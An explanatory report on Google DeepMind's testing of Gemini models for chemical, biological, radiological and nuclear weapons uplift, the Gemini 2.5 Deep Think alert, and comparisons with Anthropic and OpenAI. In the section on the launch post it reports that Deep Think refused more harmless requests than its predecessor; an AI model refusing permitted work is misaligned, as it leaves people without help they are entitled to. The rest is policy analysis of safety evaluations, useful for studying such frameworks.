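# Google's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk findings for Gemini, and the Gemini 2.5 Deep Think alert

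## What does Google test for, and what does an alert mean?

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, tests the strongest of them for how much they could help someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It follows a set of published rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, first issued in May 2024 and revised three times since. On 1 August 2025 the company announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the framework's alert threshold for CBRN risk, the first Gemini model to do so. It said it could not rule out that the model had also reached the more serious critical level, but in November 2025 it concluded that the model had not.

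The framework was first meant to prepare for later models. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that future advances might bring new risks, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* quoted the company as saying those risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models". The Deep Think alert came less than fifteen months later.

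### CBRN risk and uplift

A language model could help a weapons effort mainly by providing information. A person without scientific training might use it to learn what to do, or to find out why an attempt failed. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said that many biological threats are beyond non-experts because they do not know how much harm a given threat could do or how to acquire and use it. A model that offered plausible strategies or detailed instructions would, by this reasoning, remove part of that protection. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company rules by an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that current language models can give detailed advice relevant to creating a biological weapon.

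The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body to which Google belongs, cautions that information may not be enough to produce a weapon for someone who cannot get into a laboratory or obtain dangerous materials. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published with the model to describe its uses, limits and test results, also cautions that producing such a threat in the real world is prone to failure and requires restricted tools and specialised skills.

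A model that repeats what anyone can find in a textbook adds little danger. Developers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without generative AI. The baseline without generative AI usually includes web search. Google uses this baseline for CBRN risk, and the experts who tested Deep Think compared it with web searches.

A model's measured risk depends on the baseline testers compare it with. If they compared each new model with last year's chatbot, each release might look like a small step while the total help available to an attacker kept growing. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this problem, and some of its members avoid it by fixing a year. Anthropic compares its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. But a fixed year becomes less realistic as the world changes, and the Forum treats the right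 baseline as an open question. Google's CBRN baseline excludes generative AI but names no year, so it shifts as ordinary web resources improve. For one of its cyber levels, Google instead compares a model with the AI tools of 2024.

### From test to release

Version 2 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February, was in force when Deep Think appeared. Its process runs roughly as follows.

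1. Google works out the main foreseeable ways in which a model could cause severe harm. For each it defines a critical capability level, the smallest set of capabilities with which a model, if it had no safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of that harm.
2. It regularly runs early warning evaluations on its most powerful models to see how close they are to a critical capability level. It also tests any model that may represent an exceptional jump. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and supporting software, because other people will probably build such systems around it.
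3. When a model reaches the alert threshold, a point below the critical capability level, Google assesses how near the model is to the level itself and what risk it poses. It brings in internal and external experts as needed.
4. The company draws up a response plan, which its own governance bodies review and approve.
5. Most response plans centre on mitigations. Security mitigations protect the model from theft. Deployment mitigations limit what people can get out of the released product, for example by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or by filtering and detecting misuse.
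6. For a model that has reached a critical capability level, Google prepares a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe to release in a given setting. General release follows only after a governance body has found the safety case adequate. Google then updates the case as further testing and new threat analysis come in.

Several of these commitments are weaker than the list suggests. The review in the last step applies to general release, by which Google means public release for production use without significant restrictions, so a trial with a small group of users can go ahead without it. In version 1, Google wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols, if a model reached the thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready. In version 2, a response plan "may involve" a hold. Google DeepMind also wrote that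 its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Google's internal councils approve the response plan and judge the safety case, though outside experts and evaluators may contribute evidence. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities. The reliance on internal judgement has continued since version 2. A commentary on the April 2026 revision, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects to it and to the limited external accountability.

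### Why the alert comes early

Models keep improving between rounds of tests. Suppose Google tests a model in March, finds it just short of the critical capability level, and plans the next round for June. An improved version might pass the level in April, and nobody would know for two months. An alert threshold below the critical level gives the company time to prepare. The gap between the two must be at least as large as the most a model could gain between rounds. Any model that tests below the threshold should then still be below the critical level when the next round begins.

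In version 1, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's main training run. Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms into one measure. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It planned to design the evaluations so that a model would trigger them before it came within one testing interval of the critical level.

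Version 2 gives neither figure. In it, Google commits to testing regularly and says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress makes the safety buffer too thin. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. None of these versions defines the CBRN level as a test score, so L and g only illustrate the logic, and someone has to judge where a model is relative to that level.

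That judgement has four possible outcomes. The Deep Think card has examples of three, because Google also assessed the model for other severe risks.

| Position | Meaning | What Google does | Example in the Deep Think card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below alert | Nothing in the tests suggests that a model will reach the critical level before the next round | Continues regular testing | Automation of AI research |
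| At alert | A model may reach the critical level before the next round | Assesses how near the model is and draws up a response plan | Uplift for cyber attacks: at alert, critical level not reached |
| Cannot rule out | The evidence does not exclude that this model has already reached the critical level | Adds safeguards as a precaution and studies the model further | CBRN uplift |
| Level reached | Google has concluded that the model has the critical capability | Applies mitigations and requires an adequate safety case before general release | None |

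"At alert" is a warning that a model may soon reach a critical capability, while "cannot rule out" means Google is unsure whether the model already has it. A model can be at alert without that doubt. Deep Think and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyber risk, but Google still answered "no" when it asked whether either had the critical capability. For CBRN risk, Deep Think was at alert and Google also could not rule out that it had the critical capability.

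Version 2 defines the alert threshold but has no separate "cannot rule out" stage for CBRN risk. Google DeepMind used that phrase in the model card to explain why it launched Deep Think with additional mitigations before determining whether the model had reached the level.

All four positions describe a model without its safeguards. Google switched off the new CBRN mitigations for the Deep Think capability tests, which is the right way to learn what the underlying model can do. The results do not measure what an ordinary user could get from the released product.

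### The critical level for CBRN risk

In version 1, Google set critical capability levels only for biology, with separate levels based on the attacker's training. A model would reach the amateur level if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. It would reach the expert level if it could help someone with at least a PhD develop a novel threat capable of causing a very serious incident. Google DeepMind said it might add chemical, radiological and nuclear risks later, although its existing model evaluations already covered them.

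Version 2 replaced the two biological levels with a single level, CBRN Uplift Level 1, which covers all four kinds of weapon. A model reaches this level if someone can use it to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and that help leads to "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". According to a footnote, the increase is measured relative to not using generative AI. Most of the other terms need some interpretation.

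Google DeepMind does not define "low-resourced actor". The term most naturally means a person or small group without the money, staff and facilities of a state programme, and the company says such actors are unlikely to pose much of a threat of stealing a model. The Frontier Model Forum groups Google's level with the industry's thresholds for help to people with limited scientific expertise. But the term refers to resources, so a trained biologist working alone could also be low-resourced.

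A scientific protocol is a written procedure for laboratory work, and a dual-use protocol serves legitimate research but could also serve an attack. A model could reach the level without producing anything labelled as weapons advice, because competent help with ordinary laboratory procedures may be enough if it has the required effect on an attacker's abilities. Safeguards are also harder to design for dual-use protocols, since a student and an attacker may ask similar questions.

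Google does not say how many deaths make an event a "mass casualty event". Its one example is an event caused by a self-replicating agent, which suggests a biological agent. The definition concerns the ability to cause such an event, so meeting it does not require evidence that an attack has happened or is likely. Helping with one part of an attack does not by itself put a model at the level. An attack has bottlenecks, which are difficult steps that must all succeed, and an attacker who gets past one may still fail at the next.

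The words "significantly" and "substantial" leave the most room for disagreement, and two careful teams could look at the same Deep Think results and disagree about whether the model had reached the CBRN level. Google was more exact elsewhere in version 2. Its cyber uplift level requires a model to cut the cost or resources of a major attack by a factor of ten or more, and one of its AI research levels gives a doubling in the pace of progress as an example. The CBRN level has no such figure. Other developers use similarly open wording, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each must use its own judgement about how much uplift is too much.

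In version 2 of its framework, Google added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons but removed the separate level for experts working on novel threats. A model would therefore not reach version 2's CBRN Uplift Level 1 just by greatly helping a well-funded team of specialists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all had thresholds for help to experts or state programmes in the policies that METR compared. Google explained in a footnote why it had dropped another version 1 category, the risk from highly autonomous models, but included no such note about the expert level. It reworded CBRN Uplift Level 1 around additional expected harm in version 3 and added a lower tracked capability level in version 3.1.

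Version 2 also recommended a security level, RAND SL2, for CBRN Uplift Level 1. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five security levels for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that encode what a model can do), and matched each level to a more capable class of attacker. SL2 is the second level and does not include the extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups that Google DeepMind later added as Security Level 2+.

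Theft of the weights matters because a thief can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. Google DeepMind accepted in version 2 that a leak of weights at the CBRN level could be "highly damaging", but justified the fairly modest protection on the grounds that the attackers it had in mind had limited means. That argument covers theft by the people who would gain most from the model's help, but it is weaker for theft by a more capable group that passes the weights on.

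## What had Google reported about Gemini and CBRN risk before August 2025?

Before the Deep Think alert, Google had described the CBRN capabilities of Gemini models from 1.0 to 2.5 Pro. It found that the models were getting better at the relevant science, but judged that none could yet get an attacker past the hardest steps. These findings come mainly from two technical reports by Google's Gemini Team, *Gemini* (2023) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and from the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

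| Model | Who tested | Domains | Figures published | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | Google, with domain experts rating answers; outside groups also had access | All four, with chemistry tested only by closed questions | Numbers of questions, but no scores | "unlikely to provide CBRN information that would lead to catastrophic harm" |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0, as Google described them in 2025 | Google; outside groups for 2.0 Pro | Biological, radiological and nuclear | Some multiple-choice scores | Less capable than 2.5 Pro, and likewise unable to get a user reliably past the bottlenecks |
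| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, with domain experts rating answers; outside groups on a May preview | Biological, radiological and nuclear in the expert questions; chemistry in multiple-choice and outside tests | Multiple-choice scores, but none for the expert ratings | CBRN Uplift Level 1 not reached |

### Gemini 1.0

Google published its report on Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and later revised it. CBRN risk takes up one row of its table on dangerous capabilities, which Google defines as those that could enable large-scale harm. The tests covered Ultra, the largest of the three Gemini 1.0 models, and Gemini Advanced, the chat product that gave access to Ultra.

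For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the testers put 50 adversarial questions to the models in each domain. Experts in the field then rated every answer on a list of points, such as its accuracy and how actionable it would be for a non-expert. For chemical risks, Google used no human raters and scored the models on more than 360 closed questions about the hazards of different chemicals. Closed questions are easy to mark because they have fixed answers, but a model that can identify a hazard may still be of little use to someone trying to exploit it.

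Google also gave the model multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, so this kind of testing was part of Google's method from the start. By 2025 the company had added outside benchmarks and begun to publish the scores.

Google published no scores for Gemini 1.0. It reported in a single sentence that the results "suggest" the models were unlikely to provide information leading to catastrophic harm. Google did not say what rating would have been a concern, and it promised more detail in a later paper. It also did not measure the models against a critical capability level, a concept it introduced in its 2024 framework.

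The word "provide" leaves some doubt about what Google measured. A model may fail to provide dangerous information because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to refuse. Ultra had been through safety training, and Gemini Advanced also had safety filters. Google did not explain in its summary how the raters treated refusals. If they counted refusals as safe answers, the finding applies more to the product than to the underlying model, and would be a poor guide to what someone could get by defeating the safeguards.

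Outside groups also tested Ultra, and Google said it chose them for expertise in areas that included CBRN risk. They had black-box access for several weeks, meaning they could send prompts and read the replies but could not inspect the model itself. They designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently. Google wanted most of this testing done with the safety filters on, to reflect what an ordinary user sees. Google's account of the testing includes no CBRN results.

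### Gemini 1.5 and 2.0

When Google reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it compared the model's answers with those Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 had given to the same expert-written prompts. The answers improved with each generation, but no model reliably guided a user through the difficult steps.

Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more accurate and more detailed responses than Gemini 2.0, but that users could already have gotten many of the same concepts from 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. Much of the relevant knowledge was therefore already available, and 2.5 Pro made it more complete and easier to get.

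Google wrote in the 2.5 Pro card that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. The alert system is designed to work this way, but it depends on capabilities growing without sudden jumps, which Google calls an "approximate continuity assumption".

In the same month as the 2.5 Pro launch, Google published much milder CBRN findings for Gemma 3, a family of open models separate from Gemini. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google tested the models' knowledge of all four domains with closed questions only and concluded that it was "low". Google never used that word for 2.5 Pro. Low knowledge is a more important protection for Gemma than for Gemini because anyone can download an open model and run it without Google's filters.

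### The verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the May version of the 2.5 Pro model card, Google reported "a general trend of increasing model capabilities" in CBRN from 1.5 Pro through 2.0 to 2.5 Pro Preview, based on a qualitative assessment. It said the newest model had "detailed technical knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear domains", but that "no current Gemini model consistently or completely enables progress through key bottleneck stages." Google listed the critical capability level for CBRN, Uplift Level 1, as not reached. The technical report of 17 June repeats this entry almost word for word.

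This verdict is more specific and more worrying than the sentence on Gemini 1.0. In the text below the table, Google said that 2.5 Pro could lower barriers at several stages of some attacks for people with few resources. It found "incremental uplift" over searching openly available sources, because the model gathered scattered procedures and filled in gaps. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level because it did "not yet" get a user through the bottlenecks.

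Two parts of this reasoning fit the definition of CBRN Uplift Level 1 only loosely, because the definition requires a substantial increase in an attacker's ability but does not require the help to be consistent or complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has three bottleneck steps and that someone has a one in ten chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all three is one in a thousand. A model that doubles the chance at each step is still unreliable, since the person will usually fail at any given step, but it raises the chance of overall success eightfold, to eight in a thousand. Google's definition does not settle whether that is a substantial increase, given that the attack still almost always fails.

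Google's baseline excludes generative AI, so help that Gemini 2.0 could already give should count towards the uplift from 2.5 Pro. Comparing the two models indicates how fast they were improving, but it is also not a reason to think 2.5 Pro was below the level.

Google based the verdict on two kinds of internal test. One used open-ended questions, each about one short step of a longer route to an attack. The questions varied the type of attacker, the equipment available and the harm intended. Some were questions a non-expert might ask, while others called for a PhD and many years of experience. Domain experts judged the answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and actionability, and found some precise enough to be potentially actionable. Google did not publish the ratings or the number of questions, though it had given the number for Gemini 1.0.

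The other internal test used three sets of multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions from outside Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all three. Google treats such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score is not enough to show that a model is dangerous.

Chemical weapons remained the least examined of the four domains. Google tested 2.5 Pro for chemical risks with multiple-choice questions and outside testers, but ran no open-ended expert assessment. Even so, the "not reached" verdict applies to a level that covers all four kinds of weapon.

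Google ran these CBRN tests on the first public version of the model, released in March. The May card lists "N/A" for the updated version. Google reasoned that because the March version had stayed below the CBRN alert threshold, the update was unlikely to have reached the critical level. In June it extended the verdict to all versions up to that month.

In the card, Google described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels. In June it repeated that, outside cyber risk, models developed before the next regular round of testing were unlikely to reach a critical level. About six weeks later it announced that it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached one. Google eventually decided that it had not, so the forecast did not strictly fail, but the margin meant to give early warning had become too small for Google to be sure on launch day.

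### Outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The June technical report also covers CBRN testing by groups outside Google. For chemical and biological risks, a team with expertise in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a defined mission. They questioned the model to build a plan that would work within the scenario's time and resource limits, and the plan was graded on its science and logistics. In some scenarios the model gave detailed and often accurate help with experiments and problem-solving, but the testers found the steps "too broad and high level to enable a malicious actor".

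Another group examined radiological and nuclear risks. It asked single questions about every stage of an attack and held longer conversations about the most dangerous topics. It found the answers accurate but without enough technical detail to act on. The group did not measure uplift, so its finding does not show how much the model added to what a web search would turn up.

These results support Google's verdict, but the testing had limits. Google paid the testers and did not name them. Like other users of Google AI Studio, they could turn down or switch off the safety filters, but they had only black-box access. They tested a preview from May, not the final version. Google's own specialists then rated how severe the outputs were and noted whether any crossed a critical capability level, so Google itself made the decision that mattered under the framework. The *Gemini* entry in the AI Agent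 Index, an outside catalogue of AI products, repeats the verdict in Google's words and is not a further check on it.

### The dispute over the late model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared this with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations, with results on dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them. Google had also accepted a G7 code on public reporting in October 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its safety evaluations, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial information out of proportion to the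 public benefit.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson had first said so on 2 April.

The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, which followed on 16 April, listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among Google's tests but gave no CBRN result. Google said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he thought the missing results suggested Google had released the model before it finished testing. He added that Google might instead now be holding back results until a model was available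 to all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would come with the final version.

On 28 April, more than a month after the launch, Google expanded the card with a 17-page document on specific evaluations, according to TIME.

Google's defence is that the model was a preview. That fits its own framework, which exempts limited trials, but fits the White House pledge less well, because the pledge concerned major public releases. Members of the public could already use 2.5 Pro through AI Studio, and Google was offering it widely to American college students.

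The published documents do not make clear whether Google had finished its CBRN tests before the March launch. In the April card, Google listed the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" held before release. The May version omits the words about timing and gives the framework testing its own section. This may only be an editing change. But Google also said that the results for Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence in 2.5, which it could have used to justify launching while the new tests were still under way. Outside testers' CBRN findings came after the launch, because they used the May preview.

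On 29 August, four weeks after the Deep Think alert, 60 British lawmakers renewed the complaint in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. Nolan (2025) covered the letter for Fortune in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments with the 2.5 Pro release. They also objected that Google had not disclosed whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among its outside testers. A company spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research and Dreadnode.

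## What did Google say about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think?

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer on a problem. Google's launch post of 1 August 2025, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, describes its method as parallel thinking, in which the model generates many ideas together, compares them, and may revise or combine them before it answers. Google also used new reinforcement learning techniques, a form of training that rewards good results, to encourage the model to use the extra time. Google DeepMind wrote in the model card that this training drew on more data about multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving, and that the model also had access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. None of the extra training that Google described was about biology or chemistry, so any gain in CBRN capability was probably a by-product of better general reasoning.

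The released model is a faster variant of one that had reached the gold-medal standard at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. The gold-medal version takes hours to work through a hard problem, and Google shared it only with a small group of mathematicians and academics. The model card has no separate CBRN result for the gold-medal version. Google released the faster version to Google AI Ultra subscribers, who got a fixed number of prompts a day. The plan cost $250 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out powerful creative problem-solving AI model Deep Think* (2025).

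### Why Google ran a full evaluation

In the Gemini app, users turn on Deep Think after choosing 2.5 Pro. Google ran full evaluations of Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" between it and the 2.5 Pro models already tested. Google DeepMind (2025) had said in version 2 of the framework that it would test after such jumps. Google could have treated Deep Think as another update to 2.5 Pro and relied on the CBRN tests from March, as it had for later versions of that model.

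Google did not say which differences it meant, but the general benchmarks in the card show a large jump. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, Deep Think scored 34.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, Deep Think scored 60.7% and 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. Neither test measures help with weapons, but the results are a useful reason to look more closely, which Google did. The framework has no figure for what counts as exceptional, so the decision to retest depends on the company's judgement.

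### The wording of the verdict

Google described Deep Think's position on CBRN Uplift Level 1 in three ways in the card.

| Google's wording | What it means | What version 2 of the framework asks of Google |
|---|---|---|
| The model "has enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to be at the alert threshold | Deep Think is near enough to the critical level to need attention | Assess how near it is, analyse the risk, and have a governance body approve a response plan |
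| "Further study is required" for a final assessment | Google has not decided whether the model has reached the level | No deadline, set method or duty to publish the answer |
| Google "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the level | The model may already have the critical capability | Nothing specific, because a safety case becomes compulsory only when a model has reached the level |

These statements are consistent, because a model that has passed the critical level has also passed the alert threshold. Google needed further study because it could not yet rule out that Deep Think had passed both.

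They give different impressions, though. Google used "cannot rule out" about CBRN risk only once, near the end of the 20-page card, to explain why it had launched the model with extra safeguards. In the results table and the closing summary, it wrote only that more evaluation was needed. Someone who read just those parts could easily conclude that Deep Think was still approaching the level, when Google thought it might already have reached it. CBRN was also the only risk in the card for which Google gave no answer. For cyber attacks, AI research and deceptive behaviour, it answered "no" or "likely no".

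Google DeepMind based the alert on the model's technical knowledge in some scenarios, and reported uplift in "some stages of some harm journeys", meaning parts of the route from an attacker's intention to an attack. It was unclear whether this was enough to reach the critical level. Help with several stages might still fall short if nearly everyone would fail at the remaining ones. Google did not say what evidence would settle the question, and it did not announce an answer until November.

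In the meantime, Google acted largely as if the model had reached the level. It wrote a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. Its protection against theft of the model already matched the recommended security level. A finding that Deep Think had reached the level would therefore have changed little on launch day. The main difference is that a governance body would have had to find the safety case adequate. Google wrote that the council had "reviewed" the case but did not explicitly say that it had found the case adequate, although the same council made the release decisions.

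Google went ahead with the launch because it had concluded from its safety case that the new safeguards dealt with the risks it had identified.

### The caveats

Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think, with the new safeguards switched off for the capability tests. The released version had a slightly different prompt to guide its thinking and ran on a system that Google had changed to handle long outputs better.

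Google DeepMind did not believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment. That is plausible for changes this small, but Google published no comparison of the two versions. If the changes had any effect, they more likely made the released model slightly more capable, because detailed help with a complicated procedure tends to be long. In the app, Deep Think also uses Google Search and runs code automatically. The card does not make clear whether the CBRN testers had those tools, which could matter for tasks that require gathering scattered information.

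Another caveat in the card is that an attack faces practical obstacles, such as the need for restricted materials. These obstacles are a good reason to think a successful attack is unlikely overall, but a weaker reason to think Deep Think was below the critical level. That level depends on how much a model changes an attacker's chances, and most of the obstacles exist with or without the model. They are evidence that Deep Think was below the level only where the model cannot help someone overcome them. For example, if nobody in the relevant group could obtain a necessary material, better written advice on the other steps would achieve little.

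Google withheld the details of the attack scenarios to prevent misuse, which is a sensible and common precaution. But without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the stages in which Deep Think helped were the hardest or comparatively easy.

### The launch post and the press

In a short passage on safety in the launch post, Google reported that Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro on content safety and objectivity of tone, but refused more harmless requests. Google also wrote that it was taking "a deeper look" at the risks of greater complexity, including through "the implementation of planned mitigations for critical capability levels". The post did not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, or the alert. Readers who already knew the framework could have guessed that something had changed, but others had to follow the link to the model card to find out.

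Google published the card on the same day as the model, a clear improvement after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first card was weeks late and had no CBRN result. Google disclosed the alert promptly, but in the less widely read of the two documents.

Much of the coverage echoed the post. SiliconANGLE's launch-day headline was about creative problem-solving, and TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google’s Most Advanced AI Model to Date* focused on how the model works and how it scored. Android Central's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is finally heading to Google AI Ultra users* mentioned that Google had run more safety checks and sought expert input before the release. In India, Daily Excelsior's *Google introduces advanced Gemini Deep Think model* quoted the post's safety passage, including the line about refusing harmless requests.

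The Decoder did put the alert in its headline, *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, but its article described the alert inaccurately. It understated Google's finding by reporting that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, when Google had said that it had. It also overstated what the alert meant, explaining the threshold as meaning that the model could significantly help actors with few resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. That is close to the definition of the critical level, and Google had not decided whether the model had reached that level. Google's own wording was also confusing, since the model card calls the same threshold the "early alert threshold", the "early warning alert threshold" and simply "early warning".

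Two weeks earlier, a similar decision by OpenAI had received much more direct coverage. Fortune (2025) opened its report by adding "build a biological weapon" to a list of everyday office tasks that OpenAI's new product might make easier. Semafor (2025) ran the blunter headline *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk*. OpenAI had announced its decision in the introduction to its safety document, where journalists would see it immediately. This placement may explain some of the difference in coverage, though OpenAI's products also attract more attention in general.

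### Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar decisions

Google was the third large developer in ten weeks to add safeguards because a model might have reached a dangerous level. On 22 May, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025), Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of rules for preventing misuse and theft. OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework.

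Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and Google's model card set out the decisions as follows.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model would help | People with a basic technical education | A novice | An actor with few resources |
| Weapons covered | All four CBRN types | Biological and chemical | All four CBRN types |
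| How much help counts | Significant help to obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | Meaningful help to create severe biological harm | Significant help that substantially increases the ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| How the company put its doubt | "cannot clearly rule out" | no "definitive evidence" | "cannot rule out" |
| What it did | Applied ASL-3 provisionally | Treated the launch as High | Launched with extra safeguards and left the level undecided |

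The thresholds overlap, but a model could reach one without reaching the others. Anthropic and OpenAI define the person the model helps by skill, while Google defines that person by resources. A trained biologist working alone might count under Google's threshold but would not be a novice under OpenAI's. Only Google's definition mentions mass casualties, so on its face it is harder to meet than Anthropic's.

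Anthropic and Google had different reasons for acting when they did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next model more strongly even if it had not yet established the need. It wanted to be ready, and expected to improve the safeguards through use. Test results then gave it more reason to act. Opus 4 was clearly better at some CBRN tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Google also saw an unusual jump in capability.

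OpenAI reported only an incremental improvement. It argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" and that a series of small gains could take a model past the threshold even if no single gain looked important. OpenAI's own experts still thought that inexperienced users would need practical laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI kept to the cautious approach for its next major release and described GPT-5's reasoning model in almost the same words.

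Both "no definitive evidence" and "cannot rule out" describe an undecided question, though the first sounds more reassuring. The companies differed more in how they responded. OpenAI adopted the High classification for the launch. Anthropic applied a published standard with listed requirements, but said it might return to the lower standard if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need the higher one. Google's framework sets out a process for choosing and reviewing safeguards against misuse, not a fixed package of them, so outsiders had less to check Google's precautions against.

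NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying its system as High without definitive evidence of risk. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis, pointed out that this made OpenAI's case for safety depend on its safeguards for the first time. With Deep Think, Google's case on CBRN risk also came to depend on safeguards. Google had defended the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the grounds that the model could not get an attacker past the hardest steps, but it could no longer be sure of that with Deep Think.

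Three similar decisions in such a short time suggest that the strongest models were all nearing a similar level of risk, but the companies' judgements were not entirely independent. All three tested their models with questions from LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests by the research organisation FutureHouse, and all three drew on the work of SecureBio, a biosecurity group. If the tests or SecureBio's advice overstated the danger, that would probably have affected all three decisions.

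## What do the multiple-choice scores show?

The only CBRN test scores Google published for Deep Think came from multiple-choice questions in three outside benchmarks, which are fixed question sets for comparing models. The questions cover biology and chemistry, but not radiological or nuclear weapons. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on all three. Google DeepMind showed the scores in a chart but didn't state them or the size of the gains in the text.

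The gains are good evidence that Deep Think knew more of the relevant science than earlier models. They are much weaker evidence about whether it had reached the critical level, partly because of what the questions cover and partly because models had already outperformed human experts on some of them.

### The virology questions

SecureBio's VMQA is an earlier version of its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The research organisation Epoch AI outlines both in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, its analysis of the tests that eight AI companies use. SecureBio wrote the VCT questions to measure how well a model can work out what has gone wrong in a complex virology procedure. Many combine text with images, and many depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down. SecureBio also tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find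 on the internet.

The test is very hard for people. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, the highest result when Epoch AI wrote its analysis.

Neither figure is comparable with Google's scores. SecureBio tested the experts by asking them to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Google used a single-choice version, which is easier for models, partly because a guess is more likely to be right. If a question has four statements and one or more of them can be correct, there are 15 possible answers, so a random guess has about a 7% chance of being right. With one correct option out of four, the chance is 25%. A model that scored 44% on Google's version would therefore not necessarily have done twice as well as the virologists.

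The questions are also so specialised that they are reaching the limits of what experts agree on, according to Epoch AI. A competent virologist might defend some of the model answers that are marked wrong.

### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in July 2024 to measure whether models could do the everyday work of biology research. It has 2,457 questions in eight categories, and Google reported results for three of those categories.

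- In ProtocolQA, a model has to find the error that the question writers have introduced into a laboratory procedure.
- SeqQA covers the reading and manipulation of DNA and protein sequences.
- Cloning Scenarios are problems with several steps about planning and interpreting molecular cloning, a standard way of copying and recombining DNA. FutureHouse expected each to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes.

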